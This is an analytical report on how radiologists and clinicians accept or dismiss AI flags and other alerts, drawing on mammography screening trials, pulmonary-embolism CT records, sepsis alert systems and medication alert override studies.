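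The 2025 paper *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* tracks the flags for 54,991 of these women by who raised them. The table combines figures from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. Some counts are calculated from the published percentages and totals, and the last column is calculated by division.

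| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled (PPV) | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) | 9.7 |
| All three | about 480 | about 395 (82.6%) | about 135 (34.2%) | 28 |

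The PPV of 2.5% fits the results of the main trial, even though it looks like a misprint for 25%. The AI missed only 23 of the 269 cancers that the trial found, so there can't have been many among women whom only radiologists had flagged. A PPV of 25% would put 90 cancers in that group alone.

In the first two rows, one reader out of three flagged the mammogram and the other two called it normal. The consensus discussion recalled women three times as often when the lone flag came from a radiologist as when it came from the AI. But the AI's lone flags led to about twice as many cancer diagnoses per flag. Subtracting the two-radiologist results from the three-reader results in the main paper shows that 11 of the 19 cancers found after a lone AI flag were invasive, and that 5 of those were larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes.

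Dembrower and colleagues suggest in their 2023 paper that readers tend to dismiss a lone AI flag because they know two colleagues have already found nothing suspicious. This is partly reasonable, since those colleagues read the mammogram independently. But when only one radiologist flagged a mammogram, two readings had also found nothing suspicious, one by another radiologist and one by the AI, and the readers discussing the case were much more likely to recall the woman.

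The third and fourth rows, in which two of the three readers flagged the mammogram, are harder to explain by deference to colleagues. When those two were both radiologists, the readers recalled 57% of the women after discussion, even though they could see that the AI's score was below its cut-off. When the two were the AI and one radiologist, they recalled only 39%, and cancer was ten times as common among the women recalled as when both were radiologists. The readers seem to have given the AI too little weight both when it flagged a mammogram and when it didn't, as Agarwal and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

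Another possibility, which the researchers acknowledge according to AuntMinnie, is that the signs in AI-flagged mammograms were less obvious to radiologists. A reader who sees nothing wrong at the marked spot has a reason to dismiss the flag even if they trust the software. The AI's mark did match the site of the tumour in all 19 cancers that it alone found.

In one of the 19 cases, a 55-year-old woman with a score of 73 had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node. In another, a 49-year-old with a score of 54, barely above the cut-off, had a 6 mm invasive tumour that hadn't spread. Both radiologists had called each mammogram normal, but the consensus discussion overruled them. A reader who routinely dismissed borderline scores would have missed the second cancer.

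### What a PPV of 22% says about the dismissed flags

The 1,800 women whose lone AI flags the discussion dismissed must have had a much lower risk of cancer, on average, than the 86 women the readers chose. The readers chose those 86 because their mammograms looked the most worrying. If the dismissed women had also had a 22% chance of cancer, nearly 400 cancers would have been missed, more than the whole trial found.

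How much lower is unclear, because a high PPV among the recalled women is possible whether readers dismissed few tumours or many. If the AI flagged a few alarming shapes and a great many harmless specks of calcium, careful readers would recall the alarming shapes and dismiss the specks, and the PPV would be high even though they had missed almost nothing. The PPV would also be high if readers demanded very strong evidence and dismissed dozens of moderately suspicious tumours.

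The useful number would be the cancer risk among women who were nearly recalled. By a rough calculation, if the readers had discussed and then recalled women flagged only by AI as often as women flagged by only one radiologist, they would have recalled 182 more women. If 3.4% of them had cancer, the rate among women recalled on one radiologist's flag, the extra recalls would have found about 6 more cancers, and about 176 would have been needless. The readers accepted that trade-off for a colleague's flags. If only 0.5% had cancer, the extra recalls would have found about one more cancer, and most people would think the readers were right not to make them.

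Only later diagnoses can show which is closer to the truth. The Stockholm team planned a 23-month follow-up that would include interval cancers that a radiologist or the AI had flagged but the consensus discussion had dismissed. The team doesn't appear to have published the results yet.

### Prompts to look again in Germany

In the PRAIM study, the German programme with the "safety net", the AI's flag went first to a single radiologist. The software showed its prompt only after the radiologist had called the mammogram unsuspicious, so most of the prompts that were never shown were probably for mammograms the radiologist had already found suspicious.

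Radiologists saw 2,233 prompts and accepted 1,077. An accepted prompt sent the mammogram to a consensus conference, where the readers could still dismiss it. They recalled 541 of the women whose mammograms reached the conference, about half, and 204 of those recalled had cancer. So about 9 in 100 prompts that a radiologist saw led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1 in 100 lone AI flags in Stockholm.

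Part of the difference is that the safety net was much more selective. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that it triggered on 1.5% of examinations, whereas the Stockholm program flagged 5.7%. A flag is easier to take seriously when it is rare and often right. The German figures also include mammograms that the other radiologist had flagged, so the AI's flag wasn't always the only one. The investigators say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist would probably have caught some of them.

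The radiologists seem to have considered the prompts. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a safety-net prompt, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI hadn't classified and 16 seconds on those it had labelled normal. Ninety-nine seconds is long enough to look again properly, but the median doesn't show whether readers who rejected prompts took as long as those who accepted them.

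Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts marked a real cancer. The investigators say the rejections may have prevented needless recalls or may have been missed chances to find cancers early, and they plan to check after two to three years.

Even then, a later diagnosis won't always mean that the rejection did harm. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some DCIS would never cause trouble in a woman's lifetime, and finding it leads to unnecessary treatment. If a radiologist rejects a prompt that marks such a lesion, the AI was correct, but the radiologist may not have needed to act on it. Doctors can't reliably tell which cases these are, so the follow-up will have to count how many rejected lesions are later diagnosed as invasive cancers.

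Radiologists never saw some of the alerts in the study. They could choose between the AI viewer and their usual software for each examination, and the label "normal" was already visible in the list of cases waiting for them. Some read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer and then switched to the usual software for the others, including those with a safety-net flag. They did this because, for much of the study, the AI viewer couldn't zoom in on all four images at once, and marks made in one viewer didn't display well in the other at the consensus conference.

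In the group where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, the safety net was triggered 3,140 times. Nobody saw the prompts, partly because the viewer lacked a zoom function, so these alerts don't count as dismissals.

### Later cancers in women dismissed at consensus

Norwegian records from before the use of AI show what can happen after readers dismiss a flag in a consensus discussion. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women who attended screening between 2006 and 2017. Two readers assessed each woman's images independently, and any flag from either reader went to consensus.

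The consensus readers recalled 19,780 women, of whom 3,024 (15%) had cancer, and dismissed the flags of another 30,242. Over the next two years, 117 of the dismissed women developed an interval cancer and 277 had a cancer found at their next screening. Together they made up 1.3% of the dismissed women, compared with about 0.5% of women whom both radiologists had called normal. The consensus readers were therefore good at separating high risk from low, but the women they dismissed were still at higher risk than those nobody had flagged. After adjustment for age and for whether it was the woman's first screening, the dismissed women's odds were 2.4 times as high for an interval cancer and 2.8 times as high for a cancer at the next screening.

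About nine in ten of the dismissed examinations had a flag from only one radiologist, the closest human equivalent of a lone AI flag. The radiologists who discussed lone flags found 697 cancers by following them up. Of the women whose lone flags they dismissed, 340 had a cancer diagnosis within two years. So they missed at most about one cancer for every two they caught this way.

The number of wrongful dismissals is probably well below 340. Some of the later cancers were in a different part of the breast or in the other breast, and some had presumably not begun to grow when the radiologists looked. Women whom the programme had recalled and then cleared also had higher odds of an interval cancer, 1.8 times those of women nobody had flagged. These women had been through further tests, so a consensus dismissal can't explain their extra risk. They may have been at higher risk anyway, or their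 findings may have been difficult to judge even with better images.

A dismissal may do more harm than a false alarm. Only 3.4% of the interval cancers after a dismissal were DCIS, compared with 20.3% of those after a recall that found nothing. Tumours found after a dismissal were also larger (median 20 mm, compared with 15 mm), although that difference could be due to chance. Women who had been recalled and cleared may have been watched more closely or have gone to a doctor sooner.

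If the women behind the 1,800 dismissed AI flags in Stockholm had the same 1.3% risk, about 23 of them would be diagnosed with cancer within two years. That is more than the 19 cancers found when readers accepted such flags in discussion, though about 10 of the 23 would be expected even at the rate for unflagged women. The actual number could be higher or lower because a flag from software isn't equivalent to one from a colleague.

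Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting women back after one year when a consensus discussion has dismissed an AI flag. This would give readers a third option besides recalling a woman immediately and waiting two years, for flags that are worrying but don't justify immediate recall. It would also have added about 30,000 mammograms over the period they studied, nearly all of them normal.

### A visible cancer and a mark nobody could confirm

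When a consensus reader dismisses an AI mark and a tumour is later found at that spot, the tumour may have been clearly visible on the screening mammogram, or there may have been nothing to see. Both cases count as dismissals of a correct mark, but better reading could have prevented only the first. Researchers can tell them apart by reviewing the screening mammograms of women who later had an interval cancer.

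Koch and colleagues did this in Norway with the Transpara software, which gave 40% of the interval cancers they studied its top score of 10. Four radiologists who knew the later diagnosis then reviewed 120 of these and found that the software had marked the right spot in 93.

The radiologists judged the cancer obvious in 13 of the 93 and found a subtle but meaningful sign in 12. In another 31 they saw something at the spot, but it was too vague for a recall to be likely. They considered the remaining 37 mammograms normal even though they knew where the tumour was. So only 25 of the 120, or 21%, were both correctly marked and visible enough that a reader might have acted.

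The original radiologists never saw the AI's marks, so they did not dismiss them, but the results show what readers would have faced. The AI marked both views of the breast in 12 of the 25 more visible cancers but in only 14 of the other 68. A consensus reader who sees a mark in one view and nothing in the other will usually dismiss it, and here would often have done so when a tumour was developing.

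A rough calculation shows why readers can't recall all these women. If a programme screens 100,000 women and the AI gives 8% of them a score of 10, as it did in the German unit that Lehnen and colleagues studied, it will flag 8,000 women. At Norway's usual rate, about 180 of the women screened will have an interval cancer, and about 72 of those will be among the 8,000. On Koch's figures, the AI will have marked the right spot in 56 of the 72, but the cancer will be reasonably visible in only 15. Koch and colleagues estimate that recalling everyone with a score of 10 would make Norway's recall rate two to four times its present level.

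Hindsight is a problem here too. Radiologists who know where a tumour grew will find signs that they would have passed over in a pile of ordinary mammograms, so even the 15 looks optimistic.

A newer version of the software may mark fewer things that people can't see. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewed 46 interval cancers from a programme that used tomosynthesis, which builds a stack of thin slices from X-rays taken at several angles. The AI had marked the right spot in 16. Of these, 10 were obvious or showed a meaningful sign, and only one looked entirely normal to the radiologists. That is a much smaller share than in Koch's review, but the numbers are small, and the slices may have made tumours easier for people to see.

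"I can't see anything there" is therefore a good reason to dismiss a flag if the AI responds to the same shapes a radiologist looks for, because the radiologist can then check the flag by eye. It is a weaker reason if the AI, like EchoNext, detects patterns that people can't see. The 37 normal-looking mammograms suggest that the AI sometimes did detect such patterns. Some of those marks may have been correct by chance, though, since software that marks thousands of spots will sometimes mark one where a tumour later grows.

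Looking more closely at the same image won't help with flags of this kind, but a different test might. Koch and colleagues mention other imaging techniques and shorter gaps between screenings for women with high scores. Both would cost money and take up radiologists' time, and no large trial has yet shown which women would benefit.

### Earlier mammograms as a reason to dismiss

The most common reassuring context in screening is that the marked spot looked the same two years ago. Many harmless features stay the same over that time, but a tumour usually changes. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference earlier mammograms make. The study used mammograms that two AI programs had both placed in the riskiest 5%, all from women who stayed free of breast cancer for the next six years. Two radiologists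 reviewed 60 of these alongside earlier mammograms and another 60 without them.

With the earlier images, the radiologists rated 93% of the mammograms negative. Without the earlier images, they rated only 58% negative and nearly all the others "probably benign", which in Norway is enough to send a case to consensus. The radiologists knew that none of these women had cancer, so they were probably more easily reassured than they would be in practice. But they knew this about both groups, and the earlier mammograms still made a large difference.

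Earlier mammograms are about the best context a reader can have for dismissing a flag. They show the marked spot itself, anyone can check them on the screen, and some AI programs don't use them. They can also raise suspicion. Koch and colleagues looked at 24 cancers that radiologists had found but the AI had scored low. Of these, 14 were new since the previous mammogram and 5 more were growing, so the radiologists had probably caught them by comparing images.

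However, the software in the German study uses earlier mammograms when they are available, so a radiologist there who rejected a prompt because the spot hadn't changed might have counted the same fact twice.

The appearance of the flagged spot also matters. In the women without cancer, about 70% of the AI's marks were on calcifications alone, mostly faint clusters. Spiculated masses, which have spikes radiating from the centre, made up 29% of the cancers and none of the false alarms. A reader can reasonably be more doubtful about a mark on a faint cluster than about one on a spiculated mass. But dismissing every flag for calcifications would be dangerous, since 25% of the cancers in the review also showed up as calcifications alone.

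### AI in place of the second reader

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) calculated what would happen if AI replaced the second radiologist. They ran Google's mammography AI on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services and counted every cancer found within 39 months, which covers the three years until the next screening. By that demanding standard, the AI flagged 54% of the cancers and the first radiologist 44%. The AI also flagged a quarter of the cancers that appeared between screenings.

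Using the AI as the second reader would have cut total reading time by 32%, even with 60% more arbitration work. One radiologist plus the AI flagged 231 cancers that two radiologists had missed, but missed 40 that the pair had caught. Kelly and colleagues classed 215 of the 231 as high risk.

Whether women would benefit depends on how many of these 231 AI flags would lead arbitrators to recall the patient. The study can't show this, because the women had been screened years earlier and no arbitrator saw the flags. If arbitrators dismissed about 190 of them, the advantage over two radiologists would disappear.

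Arbitrators usually judge flags from human readers much better than that. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, they recalled 91% of the women with cancer whose cases reached arbitration and dismissed 53% of those without. But the Stockholm figures suggest that arbitrators are more likely to dismiss a flag raised only by AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a laboratory study in which the second reader had the final say, hints at a similar effect. Sensitivity was 85% when the first reader was AI and 91% when it was a radiologist, although the AI and the radiologists were about equally good at detecting cancer on their own.

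Many of the AI's correct flags would also have been hard to confirm. Of the interval cancers it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88% but the exact lesion in only 58%. When it missed the lesion, an arbitrator checking the marked area would have found no tumour and had good reason to dismiss the flag, even though the woman had cancer.

The AI did particularly well with women attending for the first time. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first radiologist, and its detection rate was slightly higher. Among women who had been screened before, it flagged more than the radiologists did, as one would expect if earlier mammograms help radiologists rule out harmless findings. These results also suggest that arbitrators should be slower to dismiss an AI flag at a first screening, when they have no earlier image for comparison and few good reasons to overrule it.

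Kelly and colleagues then ran the AI at 12 screening sites in London without letting it affect anyone's care. At first it flagged 11% of women at one service and 12% at the other, compared with 4% and 5% for the first radiologist. The team had set the cut-off using mammograms from 2016, and it was too low for those from 2023, which were different. They raised it after about two weeks, and the AI's rates fell to 7% and 10%.

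If the system had been live, arbitrators would have spent those two weeks dismissing hundreds of false flags. Staff who learn early that a tool's flags are usually wrong may keep dismissing them even after someone has corrected the cut-off.

There is some evidence from live use that AI flags still help find cancers after going through arbitration. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in Hungary, where the AI checked mammograms in addition to the usual double reading and sent suspicious ones to arbitration. The arbitrators accepted enough of its flags to find additional cancers. As in Stockholm, the results don't show whether they missed others by dismissing flags.

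### AI that decides how many people read

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to determine how many radiologists read a mammogram, rather than as a separate vote on recall. About half of the 105,934 women in the trial had standard double reading. For the rest, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists still decided whom to recall, and nobody had to overrule two colleagues on the basis of the software's score alone.

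*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, gives the trial's final results, which cover two years after screening. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. HealthDay reports a ratio of 0.88 between the two rates, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore showed that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse, but not that it was better at preventing interval cancers. The investigators told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial wasn't large enough to show an improvement.

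Other results are more encouraging. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. The AI group also had fewer of the more dangerous interval cancers, with 38 large tumours compared with 48, and 43 cancers of the more aggressive subtypes compared with 59.

These figures include the effect of every flag the radiologists dismissed, so they are more informative than a count of what the AI could have found. If radiologists had routinely dismissed high scores on mammograms that showed cancer, sensitivity would hardly have risen. But the trial compared two whole ways of organising screening, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the second reading of high-risk mammograms rather than from other changes the AI introduced.

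Radiologists could still wrongly dismiss an AI flag under this design. If a woman with a score of 10 got a normal result and later had an interval cancer, two radiologists had read her mammogram and decided against a recall despite the software's high-risk rating. Counting such women among the 82, and reviewing how many of their tumours were visible on the screening mammogram, would directly measure wrongful dismissals in a working programme.

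## Hospital records: which alerts are overridden, and how often rightly

Outside screening programmes, an AI alert often goes to a single clinician, and no cancer registry shows a few years later whether that clinician was right. Hospitals do log alerts and what staff did next, so overrides are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell which were mistakes.

### Lung clots on chest scans

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, uses records of 117,063 chest CT scans that 389 radiologists read at a large academic health system. Doctors had ordered every scan because they suspected a clot in the lung. The health system introduced the AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and 53,880 of the scans have both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis. When the AI detected a clot, the software moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange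 alert with a preview of the suspicious image.

Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans the AI flagged, and no clot in 97% of those it didn't flag. This gap comes mostly from how rare clots are, although the researchers conclude from it that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. Because clots are rare, the AI cleared about 48,000 scans and flagged only about 5,700. Radiologists disagreed with it on a similar number of scans in each group, rejecting about 940 of the flags and diagnosing a clot in about 850 of the cleared scans.

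A radiologist who agreed with an alert may have found the clot before the alert arrived, because for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts came after the scan was open. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, so the alerts seem to have led to few extra diagnoses, unless some other change hid an increase.

A rejected flag in these records may not be a dismissal either. The software logged whether the radiologist moved the cursor over the flagged image before signing the report, and on average radiologists did this for 24% of flags. They could have noticed the orange alert without hovering over it, so they may have seen other flags too. But some of the 940 were probably unanswered, because the radiologist signed the report without considering the flag.

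### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags in a given year, while others rejected almost none. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% at the start to zero. The 95th-percentile rate, which reflects the radiologists who disagreed with the AI most, fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth.

Part of this spread is chance, because most of these radiologists saw few flags. The median radiologist read 5.4 of the scans a month, which means at most about seven flags a year. A radiologist who rejects 12% of flags in the long run has about a 41% chance of rejecting none of seven, and about a 20% chance of rejecting at least two (29%). Two equally sceptical radiologists could therefore have very different rejection rates after a year, so a hospital would need to follow them for longer to identify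 those who reject too many flags.

Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags on average, compared with 18.0% for male radiologists. This difference is statistically significant, but the researchers also compared radiologists by experience, workload and use of the alert, and with several comparisons, one significant result may be due to chance. Rejection rates had no clear link with years of experience or the number of scans read. Radiologists rejected a slightly larger share of flags during the day (18.5%) than at night (15.4%), although this difference could also be due to chance.

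Agreement was highest among radiologists who hovered over a moderate share of flags. The quarter who hovered least (on 8% of flags) agreed with 81% of flags. Agreement rose to 88% and 91% in the two middle groups, then fell to 81% among those who hovered most (on 45% of flags). The researchers suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the last group examined the AI's evidence closely and found reasons to reject it.

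The hovering could also result from the disagreement. A radiologist who has looked through a scan and found no clot has a good reason to check what the AI marked, whereas one who has already found the clot can just finish the report. The log records every hover as one minute long, so it can't show how closely anyone looked. Comparing flags that the same radiologist did and didn't hover over would help a little, but it wouldn't show whether the disagreement or the hovering came first.

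### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags over time

In their first year using the AI, radiologists rejected about 30% of its flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully, which would be automation bias.

A fall in the rejection rate doesn't show whether radiologists have learned to tell false flags from true ones or have merely become more compliant. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 100 flags are false, and that radiologists reject 8 false flags and 22 true ones in the first year. If they learn to tell them apart, they might reject 8 false flags and 4 true ones in the second year. If they merely become more compliant, they might reject 2 false flags and 10 true ones. In both cases, the rejection rate falls from 30% to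 12%.

Wrongful dismissals also fall in both cases, from 22 to either 4 or 10. But automation bias here leads radiologists to accept 8 false flags instead of 2, and those patients may get blood thinners they don't need.

Radiologists would also need feedback to learn, and they seldom get any after rejecting a flag. When the radiologist and the AI disagreed, about 93% of patients had no further scan of this kind within 30 days. Radiologists could still have learned from the flags they accepted, or from colleagues.

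The rejection rate may instead have fallen because the alerts became harder to overlook. During these years, the vendor improved the software and built it more closely into the radiologists' queue and image viewer. If fewer flags went unanswered as a result, the rate would have fallen even if no radiologist had changed their mind about the AI.

### What the follow-up scans can tell

Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected an AI flag on the first scan, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on the second scan in 65.4% of cases, and both found a clot in 30.8%. These percentages fit a group of just 26 patients, with 17 in whom both found no clot, 8 in whom both found a clot, and 1 whom only the radiologist diagnosed.

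Clots can form or dissolve between scans, so the 17 negative and 8 positive repeat scans don't show whether doctors were right to reject the flags on the first scans. Doctors also tend to rescan patients they are still worried about, so the 26 rescanned patients probably had a higher risk of clots than other patients whose flags were rejected.

The same problem applies when only the radiologist diagnosed a clot. In 54% of those cases, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on the next scan. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, but these patients would normally have had blood thinners between scans, which may have cleared the clot.

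Death rates don't show whether the clinicians or the AI was right either. The researchers describe death rates as roughly unchanged, although deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients before the AI was introduced to 5.1% afterwards. There is little reason to attribute the rise to the software, because the AI period includes the COVID-19 pandemic and more of its patients came through the emergency department.

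### How staff answer sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts produce a more explicit record because many systems prompt clinicians to respond. In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) followed one such system, TREWS, at five Johns Hopkins hospitals for two years. TREWS is a machine-learning program that checks patients' records for signs of sepsis. When it raised an alert, a doctor or another senior clinician could open a page and record whether the patient had sepsis. TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits.

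At the San Diego hospitals that used COMPOSER, nurses chose one of three replies to an alert: no infection suspected, treatment or tests already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". The only figure for the Epic score comes from a commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which briefly reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the score's alerts in 2023.

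| System | Alert accepted | Other reply | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | 33.7% (clinician confirmed sepsis) | 55.7% (clinician recorded no sepsis) | 10.6% |
| COMPOSER | about 55% (nurse would notify a doctor) | about 39% (no infection suspected, or care in progress) | 5.9% |
| Epic, one health system | not reported | not reported | 87% |

The columns measure slightly different things. A nurse who passes an alert on hasn't diagnosed sepsis, and one who selects "care in progress" may think the alert was correct but too late. The TREWS figures also include late answers. Clinicians answered 53% of TREWS alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours.

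Staff may have read an alert and acted on it without clicking anything, or never noticed it, so Epic's 87% doesn't mean that they judged most of the alerts to be wrong. The commentary attributes the low figure to alert fatigue and workload as well as to the model itself.

The systems also gave staff different reasons to respond. COMPOSER raised only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. After feedback from clinicians, the developers of TREWS made it wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. The Epic model seems to have relied heavily on what doctors had already done. The commentary reports that its success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who has just ordered that test learns little from an alert that the order helped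 to trigger, and can reasonably ignore it.

### How many sepsis dismissals were mistakes

Henry and colleagues found afterwards that about a quarter of the flagged patients had met the criteria for sepsis. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for the patients who met the criteria and dismissed the rest, roughly 2,200 alerts.

About 51% of the confirmed alerts were therefore for patients with sepsis, compared with about 13% of the dismissed ones. So the clinicians sorted the alerts quite well, but about one in eight dismissals concerned a patient who had sepsis or later developed it, which is a lot for a disease in which a delay of hours matters.

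Some of those 2,200 dismissals were probably correct at the time. TREWS is meant to give early warning, but clinicians had to say whether the patient had sepsis now, so they could correctly answer "no" several hours before sepsis developed. Answering "not yet", with a reminder to check again, might have been safer.

The count may also miss other mistakes. Henry and colleagues' study of why clinicians wrongly dismiss alerts included only patients who went on to have at least four days of antibiotics, or antibiotics until they died or moved to another hospital. The COMPOSER researchers used a similar rule to decide who had sepsis. Both rules exclude patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, although wrongly dismissing an alert for such a patient is the worst kind of mistake.

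### What made clinicians dismiss a correct sepsis alert

The TREWS study offers some of the best evidence from routine care that reassuring context leads clinicians to dismiss alerts wrongly. Henry and colleagues examined 2,463 alerts that clinicians had answered within three hours, all for patients who had sepsis and later needed a long course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%).

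Clinicians were more likely to dismiss TREWS alerts when the patient was younger or lacked key symptoms of sepsis. These signs generally make sepsis less likely, but they were misleading here because every patient in the analysis had sepsis. Some clinicians may also have double-counted normal readings that TREWS had already taken into account.

Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss the alert when the patient was severely ill in other ways. An abnormal result has more possible explanations in a very ill patient. Failing kidneys, for example, might be due to sepsis or to the illness that brought the patient into hospital. The Queens emergency doctors similarly attributed Louie Quiros's breathlessness to asthma.

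Clinicians also dismissed correct alerts more often between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., even after the researchers adjusted for how the patients presented. They suggest that emergency departments get busier through the evening, and that a busy clinician may find it quicker to dismiss an alert than to complete the form required to confirm it. Making the two responses equally quick would be a fairly easy fix.

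Because the analysis was limited to patients with sepsis, it doesn't show how often context misled clinicians overall. It leaves out all the alerts that clinicians rightly dismissed because the patient was young or had no symptoms. If a hospital told its staff to disregard age and symptoms, it would prevent some of the 712 mistaken dismissals but also treat many more patients who didn't have sepsis.

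### Why confirmed alerts go with faster treatment

Among TREWS patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when a clinician dismissed it or nobody answered it, after adjusting for some differences between the patients. Much of this gap could exist even if the alerts had no effect, so it is not a reliable measure of the time lost by dismissing an alert.

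Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and 100 have subtle sepsis. Doctors treat the obvious cases after one hour and the subtle ones after four, whatever the software does. They confirm 90 alerts in the obvious group and 50 in the subtle group, and dismiss the rest. Patients whose alerts were confirmed then wait 2.1 hours on average, and those whose alerts were dismissed wait 3.5. Confirming an alert appears to speed up treatment by 1.4 hours, although it has no effect on timing in this example.

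Attentive staff cause the same problem, because a nurse or doctor who answers alerts promptly probably also notices deteriorating patients promptly and would treat them sooner even without an alert. When the outcome is death, the bias can go either way. Obvious sepsis may be easier to confirm and more deadly, which would make confirming an alert look harmful. But clinicians dismissed more alerts for patients who were severely ill in other ways, which would make dismissal look worse than it is.

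COMPOSER's records have the same weakness. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* estimates the wait for antibiotics for an 80-year-old man with sepsis and a baseline organ-failure score of 1 (higher scores are worse). He would wait 14.5 hours after arriving if the nurse selected "no infection suspected", and 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify a doctor. A wrong "no infection suspected" could well delay treatment, but nurses probably chose it for patients whose infection was hard for anyone to see.

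A fairer comparison includes all patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert, even those whose alerts staff dismissed. After two hospitals introduced COMPOSER, 9.5% of their patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% the researchers expected without it. But deaths fell clearly at only one of the hospitals, and the follow-up lasted less than five months. The researchers also didn't measure harm to patients who received unnecessary antibiotics after a false alert.

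*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. This suggests that such alerts may help even though staff dismiss many of them. The finding doesn't show how many more patients would have lived if staff had dismissed fewer alerts.

### The older record of medication alerts

Medication alerts are much older than AI alerts. They follow fixed rules, such as warning a doctor who prescribes a drug when the patient has a recorded allergy to it, so reviewers can judge an override by checking the rule against the patient's chart.

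In one of the best-known counts, led by Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (HealthExec, *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*). *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers only alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. The table compares these with two later counts from hospital wards.

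| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Nanji's early count | 53% | about half |
| Kidney alerts for outpatients | 78% | 29% |
| A 793-bed teaching hospital, over three years | 73% | about 60% |
| Six intensive care units in Boston, 2016–17 | 88.5% | 82% |

English hospitals seem similar. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched staff prescribe on three cardiology wards and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

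The intensive care units had both the highest override rate and the highest share of appropriate overrides. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that clinicians are careless, and may instead mean that most of the alerts are useless.

Alerts for older patients in the same units show the opposite pattern. Clinicians overrode only 2.3% of them, but reviewers judged 86% of the overrides they examined to be inappropriate. That figure is rough because they examined only about 21 overrides, but it makes sense that most overrides would be mistakes when nearly every alert should be followed.

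### Good and bad reasons to override a medication alert

At the teaching hospital, reviewers agreed with 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% of overrides of allergy alerts. They agreed with only 2.2% of overrides when the alert suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function, and with 26% when it suggested one because of the patient's age.

Some overrides in the Boston units were justified. Many allergy alerts there were for acetaminophen (paracetamol), but most of the patients had a recorded allergy to a combination pill, such as acetaminophen with oxycodone, rather than to acetaminophen alone. Other alerts warned that a patient would be on two blood thinners at once, but the doctor was switching the patient from one to the other. In both cases, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, the doctor knew an easily verified fact that the rule didn't include.

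Reviewers sometimes agree with clinicians who override kidney alerts. In the Boston units, about half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which the researchers considered clinically insignificant. So even "kidney alert" is too broad a category for deciding whether hospital staff should take the warnings more seriously.

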